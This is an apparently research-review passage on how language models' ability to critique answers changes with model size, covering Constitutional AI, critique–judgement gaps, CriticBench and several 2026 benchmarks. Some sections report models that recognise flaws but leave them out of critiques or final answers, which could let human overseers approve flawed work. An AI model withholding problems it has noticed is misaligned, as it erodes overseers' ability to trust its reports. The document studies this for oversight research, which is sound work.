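Six months later, a study by Anthropic seemed to find the opposite about which models benefit from critiques. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without having people label any answers as harmful. They gave a model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, then had it critique that response and rewrite it in light of the critique. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an invented app. In its critique, the model writes that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and in its revision it advises the user not to do it. Finally, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revised responses.

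The instructions for criticizing and revising came from a list of 16 principles, which Anthropic called a constitution. Each prompt went through four rounds, and each round used one principle chosen at random. Anthropic also gave the model a few worked examples, because without them it sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique.

Bai and colleagues also had models of several sizes revise their responses directly, without writing a critique, and compared the two procedures. Small models' revisions were less harmful when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, or at most a very slight improvement.

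A 52-billion-parameter preference model scored the revisions. It had learned to predict which of two responses people will consider less harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that its scores become less reliable at the high end. If the large models' revisions all scored near the top, the scores might not distinguish a good revision from a slightly better one, and a real benefit from critiques could go undetected.

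When the researchers read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, they found some reasonable critiques and many inaccurate or exaggerated ones. One published example starts with a question about stealing from a grocery store, and the first revision already refused and suggested food banks. By the fourth round, the critique was that the discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation involved a child. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later rounds added little.

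A model could therefore improve its response even after an inaccurate critique. The instruction to the critic already listed the problems to look for, such as dangerous, illegal or racist content, and the prompts were chosen because they tended to produce such problems, so almost any complaint would help the revision. Inaccurate critiques of summaries are riskier, since a critique that asks for the wrong fact will put that fact into the summary.

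This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In OpenAI's experiment, small models had to find a specific omission or error and then correct it, and they failed. In Anthropic's, the critique gave a small model an extra step to spell out a problem that its instructions had largely described, and a large model could do without that step. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compared revisions with the original summaries, which its small models failed to improve. Anthropic compared revisions made with a critique to revisions made without one, and a small model's critiqued revision can be better even if neither is very good. "Small" also means different things in the two papers, because Anthropic gives model sizes in parameters and OpenAI gives them as loss.

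Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of critiques at different sizes. It shows that the benefit of writing a critique before revising can shrink as a model grows, even while the model gets better at recognizing problems. When Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of responses, many chosen to be difficult, larger models more often picked the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Reasoning step by step before choosing significantly improved the larger models' accuracy. Anthropic kept the critique step for its main experiments anyway, because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms.

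Work on small models in 2025 suggests that a critique step doesn't make self-improvement safe for them. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied Anthropic's method to Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Harmlessness scores improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of collapse, a deterioration that can follow when a model trains on text written by models. The paper attributes this to revisions that were too poor to learn from, and recommends having a stronger model check them first. The 40% improvement is the effect of the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how much the critiques contributed.

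Factors other than size may also matter at this scale. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) prompted several small models to review their own responses as an "ethical evaluator" and then rewrite them, with instructions to refuse politely and explain why. Only one, a Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, consistently turned blunt refusals into explanations.

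## Measuring generation, judgement and critique in the same model

Saunders and colleagues designed another test for their five models to compare critique with generation on a single scale. The test uses each skill to choose an answer, then scores that answer.

### Three scores on one scale

The test gives each model three scores:

- G, for generation: the model writes one answer, and the score is that answer's quality.
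- D, for discrimination, which this report calls judgement: the model writes N answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The score is the quality of the answer it considers least likely to be flawed.
- C, for critique: the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the problem is. The score is the quality of the answer with the least serious valid critique.

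On the four tasks that a program could grade, the program, rather than a person, marked each critique valid or invalid. The critique–judgement gap is D minus C. D minus G and C minus G show how much a model could improve its answers by using its own judgement and its own critiques, respectively.

Having a model choose between answers to the same question avoids two problems with the simpler method of counting correct verdicts. The weakest models' summaries were flawed so often that those models could score well by calling everything flawed. A judge can also score well by noticing which questions are hard.

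One quality measure for summaries was a win rate. Labelers compared the chosen answer with an ordinary answer from the same model, so G was 50% at every size. Even a perfect judge can't win every comparison. If the ordinary answer is one of the N, the judge chooses that same answer 1/N of the time, which counts as half a win, and otherwise chooses a better one and wins. Its maximum win rate is therefore (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N), or 1 − 1/(2N). That is 75% for N = 2, which Saunders and colleagues used for their main results, and about 94% for N = 8. Labelers sometimes declared a tie, which lowers the maximum a little.

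Accuracy is easier to follow when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and writes two independent answers. Both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so the choice between them makes no difference in those cases. In the other 48%, one is right and one is wrong. If the model's judgement picks the right one in 80% of these pairs, its accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 74.4%. If its critiques lead to the right one in 70% of them, its accuracy is 69.6%, and the critique–judgement gap is 4.8 points.

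| Way of choosing | Mixed pairs settled correctly | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice (G) | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Critique (C) | 70% | 69.6% | 54.8% |
| Judgement (D) | 80% | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 84% | 62% |

Each win rate is (1 + accuracy − G's accuracy) / 2. The perfect judge gets 62% instead of 75% because two right answers or two wrong ones count as a tie.

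The size of the gap depends on how often the pairs are mixed. If the generator were right 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs would be mixed, and the same two skills would produce a gap of 1.8 points. A gap can therefore shrink as models improve even if their critiques get no closer to their judgement. The example also assumes the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always got the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong would never produce a mixed pair, and all three scores would be equal. These problems affect summaries less, because one flawed summary can still be better than another.

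### Results for summaries and program-graded tasks

Choosing an answer by judgement and choosing one by critique both beat taking a single answer on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. In that sense, critique was ahead of generation. Critique also beat judgement on addition, reading comprehension and, in an appendix, alphabetizing, but judgement did better on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique names a clause that fails.

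For summaries, judgement and critique may have moved slightly further ahead of generation as models grew, while the gap between critique and judgement stayed about the same. For most of the program-graded tasks, that gap may have shifted in critique's favor with model size. For reading comprehension it shifted in judgement's favor, possibly because critique was already close to the best possible score. Saunders and colleagues saw no consistent trend and concluded that the gaps depend on the task.

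This is the most direct support for OpenAI's claim that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing, but it is weak and depends on how many summaries the model chooses among. When Saunders and colleagues increased that number, the gain from judgement still grew slightly with model size, but the gain from critique did not. Choosing the best of four by critique beat choosing the best of two, but choosing the best of eight was possibly worse than choosing the best of four. A larger set is more likely to include a bad summary whose flaws the critic misses, and that summary then looks like the best one.

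### Why critique can beat judgement

A model could explain a flaw better than it could detect one because a person or program checks its critiques. Suppose the critic has to criticize two sums, one right and one wrong. No critique of the right sum can be valid, so the critic doesn't need to know which sum is wrong. If it names a wrong digit in the wrong sum 40% of the time, the checker settles those cases correctly, and a coin toss gets half of the rest right. The total is 40% + 30% = 70%, the critique figure in the example above, even though the critic misses most flaws. To match the judge's 80%, the critic would have to find the flaw only 60% of the time.

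Having a person involved helps with critique but not with judgement. Saunders and colleagues describe this help as a real advantage, provided that critiques are easy to check. Because of it, a negative gap is weak evidence that a model can state everything it recognizes. A positive gap is more informative, because critique fell behind despite the help. The 3-SAT result is particularly puzzling, since the obvious way to tell that an assignment is wrong is to find a clause that it breaks. The models could apparently tell, to some extent, that an assignment was wrong without being able to identify the clause.

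The test also favored judgement because the researchers read the model's probability of a flaw directly from the network, but for summaries they judged critique by a single text written with some randomness. Critique improved when the model wrote more than one. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each summary than when they saw only the one the model rated most helpful of eight, and they did better with that one than with a single critique. Even so, critique seemed to fall short of judgement.

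Another test used no human checker. The largest model had to pick the honest summary from pairs written by people, in which one summary was honest and the other deliberately misleading. It did better when it judged the summaries directly than when it wrote critiques and rated their helpfulness. Writing more critiques per summary helped, but the results appeared to level off below those of direct judgement. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness rating favored minor complaints over serious ones, so rating severity might have worked better.

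### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

Saunders and colleagues interpreted the positive gap for summaries as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. If so, a person who relies on the critiques may approve an answer that the model itself would have judged flawed.

Training on critiques could make this worse, because the generator would learn to avoid only the flaws that the critic can explain. If the gap closed, the model could explain to people what is wrong with every answer it recognizes as poor.

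Developers could instead train the generator directly on the model's judgement. But the model learns to judge from human labels, which will be wrong where people can't see a flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A judge trained on people's labels would learn to approve code that contains it. A critic might still point it out, because people can confirm a vulnerability once they are shown one. On hard tasks, critique could therefore be a better guide than judgement, even if judgement scores higher on tasks where researchers know the right answers.

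The gap may also reflect hunches as well as unstated flaws. A judge could recognize a particular labeler's writing style and learn that this person's summaries often have mistakes, without finding any mistake in the summary at hand. People, too, can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how. Critique training might help with flaws that the model could describe, but it won't turn a hunch into a specific complaint. The best-of-N test can't distinguish hunches from such flaws.

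### Recognizing a fact and supplying it

Much of the later work measures judgement without written critiques. In July 2022, a month after OpenAI's study, Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Models of several sizes answered questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was right, and the larger models were generally better at this. The models gave only probabilities, so the study did not test whether they could explain their doubts.

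Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to judge a fact before they can supply it. The larger open models generally closed this gap in fewer passes through the training text, by learning to supply the facts. Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, never closed it.

The gap between generation and judgement could also reopen with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to supply the original ones. Their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. Judgement did worse than generation when a fact changed. After training on the new version, the models supplied the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct, so as critics they would approve an outdated answer.

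Among commercial models, the smaller versions had wider gaps between generation and judgement. Companies make many of these by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small models kept more of their ability to judge answers than of their ability to recall facts, but they were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones. In Google's Gemini 3 family, this bias towards acceptance grew as the models got smaller. GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest, declined to answer most questions about poorly covered facts, but it was less cautious when judging others' answers. Longer reasoning made little difference to generation or to overall judgement at any size.

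Raw percentages can exaggerate the gap between generation and judgement, because guessing gives 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question but almost none on a basketball score. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best-of-two test, in which the model chooses between two of its own answers, gives a fairer comparison. If the model had an even chance of being right on every game, and could reject its own wrong scores as easily as the ones the researchers supplied, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model's own mistakes tend to seem plausible to it and it may give the same wrong score twice.

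These results still bear on critique, because the most useful way to criticize a wrong fact is to give the right one. A model that can reject a wrong score but can't recall the real one can do little more than say the score is wrong. For simple facts, the gap between judging an answer and supplying the right one is therefore close to the gap between judgement and critique, and it narrows as models grow and as training covers the facts more thoroughly. This doesn't apply to faulty arguments, where a critic can point to the bad step without knowing the right conclusion.

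### Weak solvers that appear to be strong critics

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, reported a much larger lead for critique. They had eight models write mathematics questions for one another, answer them and criticize the answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, then judged the answers and the critiques. The researchers measured how many of each model's answers GPT-5.4 judged correct and how often GPT-5.4 agreed with the model's verdicts on other answers.

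| Model | Answers correct | Agreement with its critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.9% | 93.9% |

Marro and colleagues concluded that a critic doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to check someone else's solution. If that were right, critique would barely depend on general capability, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would be as good a critic as models that answer six times as many questions correctly.

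The agreement figures can't support this conclusion. Marro and colleagues also report an F1 score for each critic, which combines how often its positive verdicts are right with how many of the true positives it finds. F1 ignores cases where both the critic and the reference model give the negative verdict. If there are no such cases, F1 equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the agreement rate. This formula gives exactly the reported 0.976 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and matches the reported scores of the other seven critics to within about 0.001. The test therefore contained almost no cases where both gave the negative verdict. A critic that always gave the positive verdict would have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least as often.

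Other results from the same study suggest that the weak models were not good critics. Before submitting a question, each model had to check its own proposed answer, and the other models then looked for faults. Each model had up to five attempts on each of 44 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 35 questions that passed its own check but failed the other models' checks. Phi-4 had 29, and the four strongest models had none. Critics also let some wrong answers through. On 62 questions, answers from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 survived criticism, and on nine of those the two answers contradicted each other.

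Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, found a looser connection between answering and critique. Their benchmark contains 3,872 chains of reasoning that six models wrote to answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Eleven critics marked each step as right or wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the highest overall score, 67.9, compared with 37.2 for random guessing.

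Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better critics, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered relatively well but scored only 42.1 as a critic, below the 46.4 of the 3-billion-parameter version. Gemma-4-E4B answered less accurately but scored 50.5 as a critic. The worked examples that Zhao and colleagues included in the critics' prompt partly explain these exceptions. Without the examples, Gemma-4-E4B fell to 38.1, below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and barely above guessing. The smaller Qwen model scored higher than the larger one with or without the examples.

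Like Saunders and colleagues, they used the critics to choose between answers to the same question, but here the answers came from several generators. Choosing at random was right 47.5% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash was right 59.4% of the time. Gemma-4-E4B marked steps better than the small Qwen model but was slightly worse at choosing answers (51.6% against 52.7%), so skill at finding errors doesn't always lead to a better choice of answer.

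### Critiques that stay in the reasoning

Reasoning models allow a more direct test for unstated flaws, because some developers let users read the model's reasoning before the answer. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) planted a faulty premise in each of 4,623 requests for recommendations to test whether a model would raise the problem unprompted. In one request, a shopper wants a pocket-sized item for keys that can also hold a half-gallon water jug. In another, a shopper asks which of two weight benches will hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" without giving either weight.

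Seven models returned reasoning that the researchers could read. Across their 31,172 responses, the models identified the faulty premise in their reasoning about 79% of the time, but in their final answers only about 58% of the time. When they identified it in their reasoning, they left it out of the final answer 26.9% of the time. The three language models that made these assessments were checked on 500 final answers, and they agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on whether the answer had pointed out the problem.

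The rate varied only moderately between models:

| Model | Parameters | Noticed flaws left out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 26.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | not published | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | not published | 19.9% |

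The smallest model in each family left out the most, but tripling the size from 122 billion parameters made no difference. GPT-5.5 returned readable reasoning for only 3,434 of the requests, so its lower rate may be partly due to which requests those were.

Some of these omissions were probably reasonable. Models didn't mention 73% of the problems they noticed in requests that lacked necessary information, compared with 12% in requests that depended on information the system didn't have. One of the weight benches had a stated limit of 600 pounds and the other had no stated limit. A model might notice that the shopper gave no weight and recommend the first bench, as a sales assistant might. Excluding requests that lacked necessary information, the overall omission rate falls to about 19%, which still includes thousands of responses in which the model noticed a contradiction, an unverifiable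 claim or an improper request and didn't mention it.

Chen and colleagues also tested requests without a planted flaw, and only 0.55% of the final answers wrongly reported a problem. The models could probably mention more of the problems they detect without raising many false alarms, although nobody has tested this on the same requests.

This differs from the 2022 gap in two ways. First, Saunders and colleagues always asked for a critique, so their models fell short because they couldn't state a flaw well enough, whereas the models in *RPCBench* had often already stated the flaw but left it out of their answers. Second, the flaws were in the user's request rather than in another model's answer, and a model may be more reluctant to contradict a user. A critic explicitly told to look for errors would probably leave out less.

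### Where critique is ahead, behind or level

| Measure | Critique compared with generation | Critique compared with judgement | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-two, summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Ahead | Behind | Lead over generation may grow slightly; gap to judgement constant |
| Best-of-two, 3-SAT (Saunders and colleagues) | Ahead | Behind | No clear trend |
| Best-of-two, addition, alphabetizing and reading comprehension (Saunders and colleagues) | Ahead | Ahead, with help from the checker | Depends on the task |
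| Single facts (Davidson and colleagues) | No written critiques; judgement ahead | Not measured | Judgement's lead narrows |
| Mathematics answers and critiques (Marro and colleagues) | Apparently far ahead for weak models, about level for strong ones | Not measured | Unreliable, because of the missing negative verdicts |
| Steps in audio reasoning (Zhao and colleagues) | No common scale; rankings differ | Not measured | Usually better with size, with exceptions |
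| Faulty requests (Chen and colleagues) | Not measured | Behind: 27% of noticed flaws go unstated | Slightly smaller shortfall in some larger models |

Only the best-of-two test scored written critiques and answers on one scale across several model sizes, and its models were trained by imitation in 2022. In that test, critique improved with size about as fast as judgement and may have improved slightly faster than generation. The later results on facts make it less likely that critique pulls steadily ahead of generation as models grow, at least where a critic needs to recall the right answer to explain what is wrong.

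## Benchmarks of critique run across model sizes

The best-of-two test takes a lot of work, because each model has to write its own answers and, for summaries, people have to rate them. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers takes much less. Researchers collect answers they know are right or wrong, ask models of many sizes to analyze each one and give a verdict, and plot the accuracy of the verdicts against model size. Every critic reads the same answers, so larger critics don't get answers that are harder to judge. However, the shape of the curve depends on which answers the researchers picked and how they scored the verdicts.

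### How Google built CriticBench

Luo and colleagues built their CriticBench in October 2023 from three existing sets of questions. A different benchmark with the same name appeared in 2024. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks, and TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A program can mark all the answers by comparing numbers, running tests on the code or matching a multiple-choice option. PaLM-2 models of five sizes answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for the programming tasks, which produced 780,000 answers.

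For each question, the researchers then kept only one right and one wrong answer from each generator, which left 15,000 answers. They wanted wrong answers that would fool a critic, so they chose from those that gave the most common wrong result. For example, if 50 of 100 answers were right, 40 gave the same wrong result and 10 gave another, they chose from the 40. For code, they chose as the wrong answer a program that passed as many tests as possible but failed at least one. For the other two sets, they also favored answers with more reasoning, because a longer wrong answer is more convincing and a longer right one is less likely to be right by luck.

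Next they removed questions that were too easy or too hard. For each question, they divided the count of right answers by the count of the most common wrong answer. In the example above, the ratio is 50/40, or 1.25. They kept arithmetic problems with a ratio between about 0.35 and 1.4, which included the razor problem, at 0.93, but excluded any problem that the models nearly always solved. For factual questions, the upper limit was about 2.8. For code, they kept only problems that the generator got wrong at least as often as right. They also dropped all answers from the two smallest generators because the quality was very low. The final benchmark has 3,234 answers, half of them right, so a critic that guesses would score 50%.

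### Near-chance scores and a claim of emergence

Luo and colleagues tested PaLM-2, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models, using prompts with general guidelines and a few worked examples. Each model wrote an analysis and then a verdict, and they averaged each model's accuracy over eight runs. On arithmetic and factual questions, every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing. Only the largest PaLM-2 model did clearly better, and on code even it reached just 54.14%. They were not surprised by the code result, since expert programmers also struggle to judge a program without running it.

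The AI researcher Eric Jang had suggested earlier in 2023 that critique might be an emergent ability, meaning one that small models lack and large models have, so that researchers can't predict it by extrapolating from small models. Luo and colleagues concluded that their results supported Jang's suggestion. If critique is emergent, researchers could learn little about large critics by testing small ones.

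The PaLM-2 results can't establish a sudden change. Google had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers labeled them from XXS to L. Without the actual sizes, we can't tell whether L was twice as large as M or twenty times as large, and a large jump in size can make steady improvement look sudden. The claim also rests mainly on one model, since only PaLM-2-L scored clearly above chance.

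### How gradual progress can look sudden

CriticBench's filter removes easy cases on which weaker critics would improve first. A medium-sized critic that gives the right verdict on 90% of easy cases and guesses on hard ones would score 70% on an even mixture of the two but 50% on the hard cases alone. Luo and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they tested PaLM-2 critics without the difficulty filter. Accuracy was higher on questions that the models answered with more certainty, many of which the filter had excluded.

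The prompting may also have hidden some ability. Apart from ChatGPT, which Luo and colleagues included only for reference, the models had been pretrained to predict text but not trained to follow instructions. A small model of this kind may fail to work out the task from a few examples, even if it could learn it with a little fine-tuning. In *DeepCritic* (2025), for example, fine-tuning on 4,500 carefully prepared critiques raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 34.1 to 54.1 as a critic of mathematics solutions. CriticBench also counted a missing verdict as "correct". On a set in which half of the answers are right, a model that failed to follow the format would therefore score about 50%, the same as one that guessed. Luo and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

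*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a more general explanation, attributing many apparent jumps to the way researchers score the models. If a model must get L words or digits right in a row, and has an independent chance p of getting each one right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p to the power L. As p rises steadily, this stays close to zero at first and then climbs quickly.

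The same arithmetic applies to a verdict on a long solution. Suppose a critic has to check ten steps correctly to know whether the solution is right, and guesses whenever it slips:

| Chance of checking one step correctly | Chance of checking all ten | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 50.3% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 79.9% |

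Raising accuracy on each step from 60% to 70% adds about one point to the critic's verdict accuracy, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 12 points. Real critics can reach a verdict without checking every step, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. On addition and multiplication problems, performance appeared to jump with model size when only exact answers counted, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

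Too few test questions can also make small models look incapable. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. CriticBench has about 1,000 answers per task, so a score near 50% could be off by up to about three points. A medium-sized model whose true accuracy was 52% would be hard to distinguish from one that was guessing. The 54.14% score on code is even less certain, because its 1,082 examples come from at most 164 programming problems.

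*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two sets of exam questions with the probability that the model gave to the right option. Performance still began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Nobody has rescored CriticBench with a continuous measure, so its apparent threshold could be real. Luo and colleagues' result is better evidence that most models in 2023 were useless as critics of hard cases than that the ability to critique appears suddenly.

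### Planted bugs and a smooth curve

By contrast, in OpenAI's 2024 work on code, McAleese and colleagues trained models of different sizes as classifiers to estimate how likely it was that nobody had tampered with a program. They wanted to confirm that the bugs their contractors had inserted were not trivially easy to spot. The training data also included a large amount of other good and bad code, mixed to make the classifiers as accurate as possible. Small models struggled on a test set balanced between tampered and untampered programs, but performance improved smoothly with size.

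This result is compatible with much of what Luo and colleagues saw. A smooth curve can start near chance, and a benchmark that tests only a few model sizes may measure only that part of it. Hard cases alone don't produce a jump, since the contractors had also tried to make their bugs difficult for an existing critic. The main difference is probably that the classifiers had learned the task from many examples, while the PaLM-2 critics had a few examples in a prompt. But contractors may leave stylistic traces when they edit code, and larger classifiers could be better at learning those traces as well as at finding bugs.

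Critics that wrote out their objections also missed fewer inserted bugs as pretraining compute rose, both with and without critique training. But the classifiers' scores poorly predicted which bugs the critics would find. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues concluded that training a classifier was not enough to measure what a model knows, and left the gap between critique and judgement for later work. A benchmark that scores only verdicts could therefore miss part of a model's ability to write critiques.

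### Results within model families

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on both writing critiques and scoring answers. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and code. It deliberately mixes poor, middling and good answers, whereas CriticBench concentrates on hard cases. GPT-4 graded each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique given a score of 8, which GPT-4 had drafted and people had corrected. *CRITICEVAL* also measured the correlation between each model's scores for the answers and human scores, where 1 means they ranked the answers identically and 0 means no relationship.

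| Model | Parameters | Written critique (1–10) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 billion | 4.05 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 4.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | 5.57 | 0.43 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 5.20 | 0.49 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 6.03 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 3.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 3.70 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.12 | 0.33 |

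Within each family, larger models did better on both measures, and Lan and colleagues describe the improvement as steady. The Qwen models' written critiques improved by the same amount at each step in size, but the two smaller models' correlations with human scores were not statistically different from zero. By that measure, the ability seems to appear only at 72 billion parameters. The other families don't share that threshold. InternLM2's scores correlated more strongly with human scores at 7 billion parameters than Qwen's did at 72 billion.

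On a smaller set of examples, GPT-4's ratings of critiques had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.79 for a typical person, and the correlation fell to 0.47 when GPT-4 was not given the reference critiques. Critics did worse on mathematics and code, where their written critiques averaged 3.19, than on the other five tasks, where they averaged 4.92. A given model will therefore score closer to chance on a benchmark made up of mathematics and code.

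Models trained specifically to write critiques also seem to improve gradually with size. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as critics and used an F1 score to measure how well they identified errors. The scores were 12.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.9% at 7 billion, 41.5% at 32 billion and 45.1% at 72 billion. The gain per doubling in size fell from about eight points between the two smallest models to five between the middle two and three between the two largest.

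Results are less consistent on tests with images. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,471 answers to more than 500 kinds of task, most of which involve images. For Google's Gemma-3 models, verdict accuracy rose from 54.6% at 4 billion parameters to 74.2% at 12 billion and 78.3% at 27 billion. Qwen2.5-VL reached 77.7% with only 7 billion, so the jump between the first two Gemma-3 sizes may not mark a threshold that applies to other models.

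Zeng and colleagues write that models within a series improve consistently with size, but their ratings of written critiques don't fully support this. Qwen2.5-VL's critiques scored 4.8 out of 10 at 7 billion parameters, 8.2 at 32 billion and 6.9 at 72 billion, although the 72-billion model's verdicts were slightly more accurate than the 32-billion model's. GPT-4.1 gave these ratings, and Zeng and colleagues found that it tends to prefer longer and more elaborate critiques, so the drop may reflect the critiques' style more than the model's skill.

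### The same models on different benchmarks in 2026

The choice of benchmark can strongly affect how critique ability appears to change with model size. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with no critique training, on several sets of mathematics solutions. On ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 test cases, the models scored 3.2 at 0.6 billion parameters, 74.3 at 4 billion and 79.5 at 8 billion, which looks like the sudden arrival of an ability. On a set of olympiad proofs, the same models' balanced accuracy was 48.4%, 53.8% and 58.4%, which looks like slow progress from chance.

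Part of the difference comes from scoring. ProcessBench's score, like balanced F1, is a harmonic mean. It combines a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, and it falls almost to zero if either accuracy does. A critic that got 2% of the flawed solutions right and 90% of the sound ones would score 3.9, although the ordinary average is 46%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also marked a reply wrong if their program couldn't read it. That may explain why the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing on another set, Hard2Verify, where its balanced accuracy was 37.1%.

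ProcessBench also leaves large models little room to improve. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 79.8. But the gap was wide on LeanPRM-Bench, the researchers' set of 200 proofs, where a critic gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for 75.3% of the proofs and the Qwen model for 45.7%, no better than the 48.2% scored by the version half its size. Scores can therefore level off as models grow either because the benchmark is too easy for large models or because small models cannot yet do the task.

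Label errors may also lower the highest scores. For LeanPRM-Bench, a program checked a version of each proof in the formal language Lean, and the researchers marked the first step that failed, and every step after it, as wrong. But a sound step can fail because of how the model translated it into Lean. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine steps from their data without seeing the labels, it judged 26 of 60 steps from the two largest classes of mathematical error to be sound. All four commercial models they tested disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

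These results undermine any fixed size threshold for critique, because better training has reduced the size a critic needs since 2023. In that year, only the largest PaLM-2 model was clearly better than chance at checking school arithmetic. A model with 4 billion parameters can now check many mathematics solutions, though on easier cases than CriticBench's filter would have kept.

Model size has less effect when the prompt doesn't ask for a critique. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models flawed requests, most involving images, without telling the models to look for problems. The score combines how often a model points out the flaw with how well it explains and handles it. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 38.7 at 8 billion parameters to 47.4 at 235 billion, but Gemma-3's barely changed across 4, 12 and 27 billion. Zeng and colleagues found large gains in Gemma-3's verdicts across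 those same three sizes, so larger Gemma models seem to be better at finding flaws when asked, but no more inclined to mention them unprompted. Scores differed by more than 30 points between families but by less than 10 between sizes within a family, which Li and colleagues attribute to how each developer trains its models.

### Stronger models and advanced proofs

None of the size series above goes far into the range of the strongest models, whose developers usually keep parameter counts secret. AdvancedMathBench, from July 2026, compares critics by how well they write proofs instead of by size. It tested 11 entries, two of them GPT-5.5 at different reasoning settings, on writing proofs for 245 problems and on critiquing 888 expert-marked proofs of those problems. GPT-5.5 at its very high setting wrote the most valid proofs, 64.5% at undergraduate level and 48.9% at doctoral exam level.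 DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.0% and 40.0% but was very slightly better as a critic, with a balanced F1 of 65.1 against 64.9 when the critic's reasons also had to be right.

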